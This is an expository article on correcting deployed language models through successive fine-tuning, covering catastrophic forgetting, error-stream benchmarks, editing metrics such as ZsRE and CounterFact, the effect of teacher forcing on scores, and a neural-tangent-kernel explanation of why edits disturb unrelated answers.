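# Continual-learning-based model editing: correcting a model by successive fine-tuning

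## Correcting a deployed model one update at a time

Continual-learning-based model editing repairs a machine-learning model after deployment. Developers collect inputs that the model got wrong, pair each one with the output it should have given, and train the current model a little further on those pairs. They then redeploy the model and repeat the process when it makes other mistakes. The approach uses techniques from continual learning, which studies how a neural network can learn one thing after another. It shares the aim of model editing, which is to change one particular behaviour of a model and leave everything else alone.

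De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, corrected a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model answered "Windhoek" to both the original question and a reworded one, and its answers to other questions stayed the same. They used a second neural network, trained for the purpose, to find the right change. A simpler method is to train the model itself for a few steps on the question and the right answer. With either method, the changed model is put back into use. It will eventually get another question wrong, and the next correction will start from a model that already includes the first.

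An edit, or correction, is one input together with the output the model should give for it. The model as first deployed is f_0, and f_t is the refined model after the t-th update. *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in a service with many users. Over time, users' questions look less like the ones in the model's training data. Nobody can check every answer, so annotators supply the right answer only where someone has reported an error. These errors, in order of arrival, make up the error stream. Each update uses a batch of them to turn f_{t−1} into f_t, which then handles the next questions.

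### Parameters, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, or weights. BART-base, a small language model common in this research, has 139 million of them, and large models have billions.

Training sets the parameters by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer: zero if that probability is 1, and very large if it is close to 0. Calculus then supplies the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step the other way:

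θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss and α is the step size. Training from scratch repeats this step over a very large dataset. Fine-tuning starts from already trained parameters and repeats the step on a small set of new examples. Sequential fine-tuning fine-tunes the current model again for each new edit or batch of edits.

Correcting a single mistake can take only a few gradient steps. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) took gradient steps on one misclassified input until the required label had the highest probability. They made 1,000 separate edits to an image classifier with a test error of 6.3%, starting each from the original model. Plain gradient descent reached the required label within ten steps in 98.8% of cases, and needed about three and a half steps on average. But a single edit also changed the classifier's error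 rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. The required labels were random and mostly wrong, so the test was harsher than real correction would be. The size of the change also depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. It was 19.4 points with Adam and 1.8 with RMSProp applied to only one group of layers.

The side effects arise because, in most networks, the prediction for each input depends on all the parameters. A step that raises the probability of "Windhoek" changes parameters that also help produce the answers to unrelated questions.

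Adding the corrected examples to the original training data and retraining from scratch could avoid the problem, but this costs too much to do for every error. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, cite the language model LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 A100 processors and cost over $2.4 million. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, point out that someone would first have to find every passage that states the old fact, which is hard in a huge body of text. They add that the retrained model would get the new facts right only about as often as it gets any other fact right, so retraining would not guarantee the correction.

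A simple workaround is a list of exceptions that overrides the model on known problem inputs. Sinitsin and colleagues report that practitioners use such lists, but that the lists fail when an input is paraphrased or the same object is photographed from another angle.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Researchers who used neural networks to model human memory ran into this problem decades before anyone deployed a large language model. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by the fifteenth round.

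Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that further learning did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. This sharp loss of earlier learning, caused by training on something new, is called catastrophic forgetting. People forget much more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found in experiments where subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

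French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, although later studies found more thorough forgetting. Whether a network can quickly relearn what it lost matters a good deal to a memory theorist, but less to the user of a deployed model, who gets a wrong answer in both cases.

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. This lets it apply what it learns from one example to similar examples, but it also causes the forgetting, because changing the weights for a new example can damage what the network learned earlier. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, places neural networks and lookup tables at opposite ends of a scale. Adding a row for Namibia to a table leaves the row for France unchanged, but the table has no answer for an input that differs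 from its rows by even one word. An ordinary neural network can handle the changed word, but training it on Namibia can make it forget what it learned about France.

Correcting a model requires balancing plasticity, the ability to take in a new edit, against stability, the ability to keep earlier edits and the model's other abilities through the update. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) point out that researchers have mostly studied the failures caused by too much of either as separate subjects. Too much plasticity causes catastrophic forgetting, while too much stability causes what they call entrenchment, in which the items a network learned first become so fixed in its weights that it barely learns later ones. In the older networks they discuss, this happens because the weight changes shrink towards zero as a unit's output approaches 0 or 1, even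 if that output is completely wrong. A method that protects a deployed model too strongly can similarly leave the reported error in place.

An ordinary network can avoid forgetting by learning everything together. As French (1997) explains, training must present the whole set of items repeatedly, changing the weights slightly each time, until the weights suit all of them. For a deployed model, this would mean training at every update on the upstream data (the data used to train it before deployment) and every edit so far, which is close to the retraining that developers wanted to avoid.

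Early work also gave some reason for optimism. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared if a network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, because new items then resembled what it had already learned. Language is such a domain, and a language model has trained on a vast amount of it before its first edit. Zhu and colleagues still found severe forgetting when they changed a small subset of facts in BERT-family models, for example by moving a glacier from Antarctica to Asia. Fine-tuning on the changed facts alone gave high accuracy on those facts and almost zero on the others. A likely reason is that such an edit contradicts what the model has already learned rather than resembling it. Zhu and colleagues note that continual-learning methods had not had to face this conflict.

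### Two fields that met

Continual learning research has usually studied networks that learn a sequence of distinct tasks, typically without access to the earlier data, and measured how well they still perform the earlier tasks. There are three main families of methods. Penalty methods add a term to the loss that grows as the parameters move away from their earlier values. Some of them, such as elastic weight consolidation, penalize changes more heavily for the parameters that mattered most to earlier tasks. Replay methods mix stored examples from earlier tasks into the training on a new one. The third family uses separate parameters for new learning, either added to the network or reserved within it, and trains them without changing those used for earlier tasks.

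Model editing began with a narrower goal. Sinitsin and colleagues wanted to patch a mistake on one input without affecting the model's behaviour on others, and they remarked that this differed from continual learning because their setup was not sequential. Their answer was to prepare the model in advance, with a training procedure that rewarded it for being easy to correct later. In the image experiment, this brought the shift in test error from a single edit down to 0.9 points with almost no change in overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues stated the goal for language models in terms of sets. If a model has stored the facts F, and developers want to replace the subset S with new facts M, the ideal result is a model that stores

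F′ = (F \ S) ∪ M

that is, everything in F except S, plus M.

Editors that needed no special preparation of the original model soon followed. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor, a hyper-network, which is a network that outputs changes to another network's parameters. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which learns to transform the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a better update. Other work tried to find where a model stores a fact. According to the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), the method ROME traced factual predictions to particular layers in the middle of the network and rewrote a weight matrix there by solving a constrained least-squares problem. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts, but it edited them all in one operation rather than as corrections came in.

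The field still uses much the same definition. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the goal as changing a model's weights to encode one fact, written as two entities and the relation between them, without altering anything else the model has stored. It lists hyper-networks, external codebooks and locate-then-edit methods as the main techniques, but omits sequential fine-tuning, the obvious approach when corrections keep coming.

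Early evaluations hid how badly some editors handled successive edits. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, noticed that the standard test of learned editors measured each edit and then undid it before making the next, so it never tested whether an edit survived later ones. When they applied several edits in a row before measuring, they found that KnowledgeEditor "almost totally fails", while the ordinary optimisers used in plain fine-tuning did far better. They could repair the learned editor by training it on sequences of edits, but the comparison still counts in favour of fine-tuning, which until then had served mainly as a baseline.

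From 2022, researchers in both fields worked on nearly the same problem. Lin and colleagues approached it from continual learning. They trained BART-base on one question-answering dataset, then ran it through 100 batches of 64 questions, drawn increasingly from other datasets, updating it on its errors after each batch. Plain sequential fine-tuning fixed about 97% of the errors at the time of each update. It also raised accuracy on unseen questions of the new kinds from 31% to 49%, so the model was learning more than the individual corrections. But accuracy on the upstream data fell to 66.2%, compared with 80.3% for the untouched model, a serious loss though much milder than the collapse in the addition experiment.

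Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) approached the problem from model editing research in *Transformer-Patcher*. They named it sequential model editing and called it an "emergent variant of Continual Learning", with two differences: the editor receives one example at a time, and all the examples belong to the same task. They suggested that hyper-network editors break down after several steps because they learn to correct the initial model, and each edit moves the current model further from it. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the initial model in this way, but later updates undo some earlier corrections. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a fact-checking model, every correction worked when they made it, but the final model kept 59% of them.

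The two groups disagree about how much continual-learning methods help. Huang and colleagues report that standard methods, including a penalty on parameter change, did little to preserve accuracy on unrelated inputs. For Lin and colleagues, a simple penalty of that type raised final upstream accuracy from 66.2% to 71.1%, and frequent replay of stored examples raised it to 78.1%. Differences in setup may explain much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues fitted roughly thirty errors per update and could replay upstream data, whereas Huang and colleagues made each correction from a single example.

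## How error streams are defined and refined models are scored

How well a refinement method seems to work depends on which errors it has to correct and on what researchers measure afterwards. Lin and colleagues specified both in detail, under the name continual model refinement. The upstream model f_0 has learned from an upstream dataset D, and queries arrive in batches Q_1, Q_2, …, Q_T. With x for a query and y for its right answer, the error batch at step t is

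E_t = {(x, y) ∈ Q_t : f_{t−1}(x) ≠ y}

A refinement method g then produces f_t = g(f_{t−1}, E_t), and f_t answers Q_{t+1}.

Because E_t depends on the latest model rather than on f_0, two methods given the same queries can have different error streams. A method that learns a lot from the early batches leaves fewer errors to fix later, while one that damages the model creates new errors. For example, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested several methods on a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. Over a stream of 931 documents, plain fine-tuning made 415 corrections and the learned editor MEND made 672.

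The definition of E_t also assumes that somebody catches every wrong answer. Users of a real service will miss some, especially the plausible ones, so a real error stream probably overrepresents obvious mistakes.

### Building a stream that drifts

Lin and colleagues needed query streams that change in the way real traffic does. They used question answering in which the model finds the answer in a given passage. The upstream data came from SQuAD, a standard dataset of this kind. The unfamiliar questions came from other datasets in the same format, such as Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA. Each of these is a separate source, and their algorithm fills a batch of b queries from three places:

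- familiar questions, like those in the upstream data: ⌊b·α^(t−1)⌋ of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down
- the main new source at that moment: a share γ of the remaining places, again rounded down
- all the other new sources together: whatever places are left

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how fast familiar questions disappear. The parameter γ controls diversity, and a lower value includes more examples from the minor sources. The parameter β is the probability that the main new source stays the same from one batch to the next, so each main source lasts 1/(1 − β) batches on average.

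The standard setting was b = 64, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. With these values, the first batch consists entirely of familiar questions. The tenth batch has 24 familiar questions, 32 from the main new source and 8 from other new sources, and from the 41st batch onwards there are no familiar questions. The main source changes every two batches on average. With β = 0.9, each main source would last ten batches on average, which gives the model more time to adapt to it and forget the rest.

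An earlier stream generator, OSAKA, also switched between sources at random, but it took each batch from a single source and did not phase out the familiar data. Lin and colleagues generated several streams from the same settings, tuned learning rates and other hyperparameters on some of them, and reported results on the others, so that they did not tune a method to the same errors they scored it on.

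New sources appear in these streams, but the right answer to a given question stays the same. In the court documents that Hartvigsen and colleagues used, by contrast, the rules for assigning topics changed over the decades, so a later correction could contradict what the classifier had correctly learned from older cases.

### Five scores

Let Acc(f, S) be the share of the examples in a set S that model f answers correctly. Q_{<t} is all the queries from batches before t, E_{<t} is all the errors from those batches, and H is a held-out set of questions from the same sources as the stream. Lin and colleagues score a refined model in five ways:

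| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instant error fixing | Acc(f_t, E_t) | Share of the latest errors that the update corrected |
| Upstream retention | Acc(f_t, D) | Accuracy on the original training data |
| Online retention | Acc(f_t, Q_{<t}) | Accuracy on all earlier queries in the stream |
| Cumulative success | 1 − \|E_{<t}\| / \|Q_{<t}\| | Share of queries so far that the model got right when they arrived |
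| Held-out accuracy | Acc(f_t, H) | Accuracy on questions that stand in for future traffic |

Suppose three batches of ten queries arrive. The upstream model f_0 gets 6 wrong in the first batch, f_1 gets 5 wrong in the second, and f_2 gets 4 wrong in the third. The total is 15 errors in 30 queries, so cumulative success is 1 − 15/30, or 50%. If each update corrects every error in its batch, instant error fixing is 100% all three times, even though users received wrong answers to half their queries.

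The falling error count suggests that the corrections helped with new queries, but the later batches might have been easier. Running f_0 on the same 30 queries would show which. If it made 6, 7 and 8 errors, its cumulative success would be 30%, and refinement would have added 20 percentage points.

Online retention measures how well the model still answers earlier queries. Suppose f_3 answers the 20 queries from the first two batches again and gets 15 right, which is 75%. The model had previously answered each of those queries correctly, either when the query arrived or just after the update that followed, so all five failures are cases of forgetting.

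Instant error fixing measures plasticity, and the two retention scores measure stability. Cumulative success and held-out accuracy depend on both, because a refined model can do better on new queries only if it learns something general from its corrections and retains it. No single score is enough. For example, leaving f_0 untouched preserves upstream accuracy perfectly but fixes no errors. Cumulative success also changes slowly because early errors stay in the count. In the example, a perfect fourth batch would raise it only to 62.5%.

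Lin and colleagues average the last four measures to get an overall score. They leave out instant error fixing because each method has its own set of errors to fix, while the other four measures use the same examples for every method. They report each score both at the final step and as an average over the whole stream. A final value below the average suggests that the model is getting worse. The overall score weights the four measures equally, but a service whose users have mostly moved on to new kinds of question would gain less from a point of upstream accuracy than from a point of held-out accuracy.

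Some of these scores need more labels than a deployed service would have. Measuring online retention requires the correct answer to every past query, but annotators label only the errors. Hartvigsen and colleagues use a narrower measure, accuracy on previous edits, and also report edit success and accuracy on the model's original test data. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), a later study of model refinement, scored sequences of repairs by edit success and by the percentage drop in correct answers on upstream data. These scores show whether repairs work and what they damage, but not whether the model answers users' next questions better.

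### How refinement differs from learning a series of tasks

In the usual continual learning experiments on distinct tasks, the researchers know where each task begins. Some methods rely on this, for example by learning a separate representation for each task. A refinement stream has no such boundaries, because one batch can mix several sources and the proportions shift gradually. There is no obvious moment to store a finished task or switch to new parameters, so Lin and colleagues left out methods that need to know the task.

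The main new source in a refinement stream can also disappear for a while and then return, whereas standard experiments return to an earlier task only to test it. If the model has forgotten the source by then, users get wrong answers, although the new errors also give the model a chance to relearn it.

A normal training set for a task mixes easy and hard examples, many of which the model could already handle, whereas an error batch contains only examples the model got wrong. Training on an error batch therefore gives the model no practice on what it was getting right. Wrong labels are also especially harmful, because they can cause a correct response to be counted as an error, and the update then trains the model not to give it.

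Each edit also comes with very few examples. A task might have thousands, while Hartvigsen and colleagues allow only one input per edit and apply the edit as soon as the error appears. They don't assume access to rewordings of the question or to unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same. A single example specifies the right answer to one input but not how far the correction should extend.

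Access to the upstream data varies between studies. Lin and colleagues let their replay methods draw on all of D. Hartvigsen and colleagues assume the data are unavailable, because training sets are often proprietary or too large to use. They therefore needed a substitute even to measure retention, and for GPT-2 they used 1,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of its training data. A method that can replay the real upstream data has a large advantage over one that can't, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair.

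### Scoring edited facts with ZsRE and CounterFact

Research on model editing usually starts from a ready-made list of facts rather than a stream of users' queries. One of the two dominant datasets is ZsRE, which Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) created in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to train systems that extract relations from text, such as the link between a person and a birthplace. They wrote questions for each relation so that a system could extract it by answering them. De Cao and colleagues later adapted the dataset for editing. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the adapted version replaces the original answers with counterfactual ones, so that a model can't already know the answer it is supposed to learn.

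CounterFact comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which also introduced the editing method ROME. It has 21,919 records, each specifying a false statement to replace a true one. Each record also contains two paraphrased prompts and a set of "neighbourhood" prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) gives the example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model should also put the tower in Rome when the prompt is reworded, but it should still put the Louvre in Paris.

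Studies based on these datasets generally report some or all of four scores:

- Edit success is the share of edits for which the model gives the required output.
- Generalisation is the share of reworded or related inputs on which the corrected answer also appears.
- Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated inputs on which the output is unchanged.
- General capability is accuracy on broad benchmarks that have nothing to do with the edits.

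Metrics with the same name can be calculated quite differently. CounterFact's original scores compare only the probabilities of two answers. An edit succeeds if "Rome" becomes more probable than "Paris" after the prompt, even if the probabilities are 3% and 2% and the model will most likely write something else. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still defines success this way. Tests of generalisation also vary. Yang, Tang and colleagues point out that CounterFact's generalisation prompts put irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rewording it, which makes the test unusually hard for many methods.

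High locality can be misleading, because an editor that does nothing leaves every unrelated answer unchanged. *HiEdit* (2026) made 8,000 edits one at a time on each dataset and also scored how well the model kept earlier edits. Some rival methods had high locality on CounterFact only because they had largely failed to make the edits. Other studies calculate locality as accuracy against reference answers. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 38.2% for an unedited model and higher values for two edited ones. This score can't be measuring change, because an unedited model would then score 100%.

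Yang, Tang and colleagues measure general capability instead of locality, because testing a few unrelated questions can miss wider damage. They average accuracy on five benchmarks covering academic subjects (MMLU), Google search questions, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. This average is a better test of whether the model remains useful, but it could stay steady even if a few unrelated facts changed.

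Evaluations of factual editing mostly test whether a model retains the edited facts and preserves its other knowledge and abilities. They test generalisation with new wordings of the same fact, whereas continual model refinement measures held-out accuracy on different questions, which the model might answer better after learning from its mistakes. Counterfactual datasets can hardly test for this improvement, since learning that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome doesn't help with any real question. Newer datasets such as WikiBigEdit use true facts, but these must still be presented as a stream of queries before anyone can measure cumulative success.

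### Teacher forcing and free generation

The way a model produces its answer during a test can change the result more than the choice of editing method does. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let x be the prompt, y*_1, y*_2, … the tokens of the required answer, and ŷ_1, ŷ_2, … the tokens the model chooses. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own previous tokens:

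ŷ_j = the most probable token given x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_{j−1}

In teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens regardless of what the model chose:

ŷ_j = the most probable token given x, y*_1, …, y*_{j−1}

Teacher forcing is a normal training technique. It also takes little compute, because the model can process all the positions in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. When used in a test, however, it gives the model most of the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", for which the required answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The model starts with "Beyoncé", but teacher forcing replaces this with "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". It gets three of the five words right this way and scores 60%. Without teacher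 forcing, it wrongly names Beyoncé as the writer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues built an evaluation framework called WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding) to measure the effect. It differs from the usual editing test in four ways. The prompt includes an instruction such as "Please answer the question". The model generates freely. It continues until it produces a stopping signal, whereas the usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the whole answer is correct, so partial word matches earn no credit.

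They also assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had failed. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 96.8% success under the older test and 38.5% under WILD. These figures come from single edits, each starting from the original model. They then applied 1,000 edits in sequence.

| Edit success on QAEdit, Llama-2-7b-chat (%) | Single edit, older test | Single edit, WILD | 1,000 in sequence, older test | 1,000 in sequence, WILD |
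|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 97.3 | 53.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 37.0 | 1.5 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 80.2 | 19.5 |

FT-M fine-tunes part of one layer on the tokens of the answer, and MEMIT is the mass-editing extension of ROME. GRACE and WISE store corrections in added memory. For single edits, both memory methods scored higher than ROME on the older test but far lower on WILD. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning scored well above every other method on WILD, averaging 40.5% across three models, compared with about 9% for all the methods together. But fine-tuning also did severe damage, with locality of only 7.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat under WILD. GRACE had perfect locality but almost no successful edits.

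A separate experiment on Llama-3-8b shows how much each change to the test lowers the score. Fine-tuning scored 100% on 3,000 single edits under the older test. Adding the instruction to the prompt reduced this to 93.7%, switching to free generation reduced it to 80.0%, and scoring whole answers with the judge reduced it to 75.1%. The biggest drop, to 52.8%, came when the model had to end its answers itself. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly, and others added a false statement after the right answer. Teacher forcing hides these failures as well, because it fixes the length of the output.

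Some of the loss therefore comes from how researchers trained the models, and they can fix it. Yang, Tang and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same people, note that earlier editing code left out the end-of-sequence token, which teaches a model to stop. They added it for every method. Sequential fine-tuning on 1,000 ZsRE edits then scored 75.3% under WILD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with the 1.3% the earlier study reported for Llama-3-8b. The model versions differ, and other settings may too, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the token. Still, the earlier figure understates what sequential fine-tuning can do.

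Teacher forcing also inflates the scores of newer editors. Gu and colleagues tested three of them on ZsRE with exact matching, which accepts only the reference wording. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96.2% to 78.0%, RLEdit's from 93.6% to 72.5% and UltraEdit's from 89.9% to 58.5%. Before any editing, the model already scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it. By September 2026, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treated free generation as a core measure and described teacher forcing as common in earlier work.

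When a model generates freely, evaluators must still decide which outputs count as correct. Exact matching rejects harmless differences in wording. Gu and colleagues object that a judge model has its own bias, because the required answers are usually under five tokens long and the output being judged can be up to 512 tokens. In their results, AlphaEdit led RLEdit by 5.5 points under exact matching and by 25.5 points under the judge.

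Gu and colleagues also gave edited models a multiple-choice question that listed the old answer, the new answer and, in one version, an option to be uncertain. Models often failed to choose the new answer even when they could generate it. They conclude that such edits change what a model writes without replacing what it has stored. That conclusion may be too strong, since seeing the old answer in the prompt could make the model more likely to choose it. But users do mention outdated facts in their questions, and a correction that fails whenever they do is incomplete.

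## Why plain sequential fine-tuning overwrites earlier learning

For plain sequential fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues use a small learning rate and make a few passes over each error batch E_t. If θ_{t−1} stands for the weights of f_{t−1}, the update begins at θ = θ_{t−1} and repeats this step:

θ ← θ − α∇L_t(θ), where L_t(θ) = −Σ_{(x, y) ∈ E_t} log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the right answer y. The weights after the last step are θ_t, and f_t is the model with those weights.

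The sum covers only the examples in E_t, not the upstream data, the earlier edits or every query that the model already answers correctly, so the loss does not penalize an update that ruins those answers. Earlier training affects the update only through the starting point θ_{t−1}. Taking a few small steps keeps the weights near that point, and this is the only protection earlier answers have. How well it works depends on how much the new examples have in common with the old ones, which is easiest to see in a model with two weights.

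### A model with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results, so its output is w · x. Both weights start at 0. The first correction is that the input x₁ = (1, 0) should give 1, and the weights (1, 0) achieve this.

The next correction says that x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) should give 0. The model currently outputs 0.6 for it, because both inputs use the first weight. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for x₂ always points along x₂ itself, so gradient descent moves the weights along that line until the output is right. This is also the smallest change that fits x₂. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, write the rule for a single example as

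w_t = w_{t−1} + (y_t − w_{t−1} · x_t) x_t / ‖x_t‖²

where ‖x_t‖² is the squared length of the input, which is 1 for both inputs here. The update is therefore

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The output for x₂ is now 0, as required, but the output for x₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The weights (1, −0.75) would satisfy both corrections, but the update doesn't reach them because its loss has no term for x₁.

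The damage, 0.36, is the square of the overlap between the inputs, x₁ · x₂ = 0.6. Correcting x₁ raised the output for x₂ to 0.6. Removing that error lowered the output for x₂ by 0.6, which lowered the output for x₁ by 0.6 × 0.6. If the inputs had been at right angles, with an overlap of 0, neither correction would have affected the other.

Each update moves the weights closer to the joint solution (1, −0.75). Their distance from it is 1.25 at the start, 0.75 after the first correction and 0.45 after the second. Evron and colleagues prove that this distance never increases in a linear model if some set of weights fits every example. An individual answer can still get worse, as the answer for x₁ did.

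With the targets fixed at 1 and 0, more overlap means more damage. At an overlap of 0.99, correcting x₂ would wipe out 98% of the correction to x₁. Evron and colleagues reach a different result for two tasks learned once each. They find that the worst-case forgetting is proportional to

cos²φ (1 − cos²φ)

where φ is the angle between the inputs. This is greatest at 45 degrees and zero for inputs that are identical or at right angles. The results differ because they assume a joint solution of length at most 1, which forces nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical answers. In the example with an overlap of 0.99, the joint solution has a length of about 7. Factual corrections can easily resemble that example: questions about the capitals of Namibia and Zambia have almost the same wording and completely different answers.

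Forgetting can be much worse over longer sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which a linear model, after seeing each task once, has forgotten almost everything it learned earlier. Each task is similar to the one before it, but most are nearly at right angles to the final task. A stream of user questions that drifts slowly from topic to topic has some of the same structure, although it is unlikely to cause as much forgetting as a sequence designed to be the worst case.

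### From two weights to a network

For a small enough change in its weights, a neural network's output changes almost as it would in a linear model, with gradients taking the place of inputs. *What Will My Model Forget?* uses this first-order approximation to work out how correcting one example affects the model's output on another.

Let z(x) be the model's logits for input x. These are the raw scores, one for each possible token at each position in the answer, that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each parameter. A gradient step on an edited example x_i changes the parameters by

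Δθ = −α J(x_i)ᵀ g_i

where g_i holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit of x_i, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The effect on the logits of some other example x_j is approximately

Δz(x_j) ≈ J(x_j) Δθ = −α K(x_j, x_i) g_i, where K(x_j, x_i) = J(x_j) J(x_i)ᵀ

K is called the neural tangent kernel. Each of its entries is the inner product of two gradients, one for a logit of x_j and one for a logit of x_i. The entry is large if the two scores depend on the same parameters in similar ways. Putting x_i in both places gives the change on the edited example itself, Δz(x_i) ≈ −α K(x_i, x_i) g_i. Combining the two equations removes α and g_i:

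Δz(x_j) ≈ K(x_j, x_i) K(x_i, x_i)⁻¹ Δz(x_i)

In the two-weight model, the gradient of the output is the input. With x₂ as the edited example, K(x₁, x₂) is 0.6, K(x₂, x₂) is 1, and the output for x₂ changes by −0.6. The formula gives a change of −0.36 for x₁, the same damage as before.

In a language model, the same mechanism can connect examples that have nothing obvious in common. One case in *What Will My Model Forget?* involves FLAN-T5, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions. The model answered "Media Release" to a multiple-choice question about which type of research is unsuitable for evaluation, and the correction changed this to "Behavior study". Afterwards, the model got an old question wrong. It had correctly judged "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" to be duplicates, and now it answered "not duplicates". The logits for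 the first token of each answer show what happened:

| Token | Research question, before | Research question, after | Duplicates question, before | Duplicates question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | – | – |
| Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | – | – |
| Not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −2.23 | −2.63 |

On the research question, the scores for "Not" and "Duplicates" fell by more than 3 points, but the answer didn't change because both tokens already had probabilities close to zero. About 8% of the fall in "Not" and 11% of the fall in "Duplicates" carried over to the other question. The two tokens were almost tied on that question, so the small difference between these carried-over drops was enough to reverse their order.

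The training loss does little to prevent such drift. For each wrong token, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit equals the token's probability. When that probability is near zero, the logit can move a long way without noticeably changing the loss on the edited example.

These small effects accumulate over a sequence. *What Will My Model Forget?* first fixed single errors in FLAN-T5-Large, starting from the original model each time. On average, the model lost about 0.15% of its correct upstream answers per fix. When the paper fixed the errors one after another, the model lost 3.3%, even with a learning rate ten times smaller. More than 95% of the fixes worked immediately, but only 82.6% still worked at the end.

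### Where the kernel account falls short

If the kernel fully explained forgetting, we should be able to use it to forecast which answers a correction will break. Computing the full kernel is usually impractical, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens it has roughly 1 to 2.5 billion entries even for a one-token answer. *What Will My Model Forget?* therefore trained a small language model to estimate a much simpler kernel, with one number for each pair of output positions, and used the resulting forecasts to choose examples for replay.

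The forecasts were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that occur with the share of actual failures that the forecast catches. A perfect forecast scores 100. The baseline predicts that frequently forgotten examples will be forgotten again. When corrections trained all the weights, the simplified kernel scored 57.2 on BART0, another instruction-following model, compared with 55.8 for the baseline. On FLAN-T5-Large, the kernel scored 40.9, compared with 48.4 for the baseline. The kernel's small advantage on BART0 disappeared when the corrections came from unfamiliar kinds of task.

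Some of the failure comes from simplifying the kernel. If corrections train only the final layer, the exact kernel can be computed from the model's internal representations of the two examples. Forecasts based on the exact kernel beat the baseline on BART0 (69.6 to 63.0) and FLAN-T5-Large (68.4 to 60.0), but not on the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5. They still made many mistakes, partly because a correction takes many gradient steps and the derivation accounts for only one.

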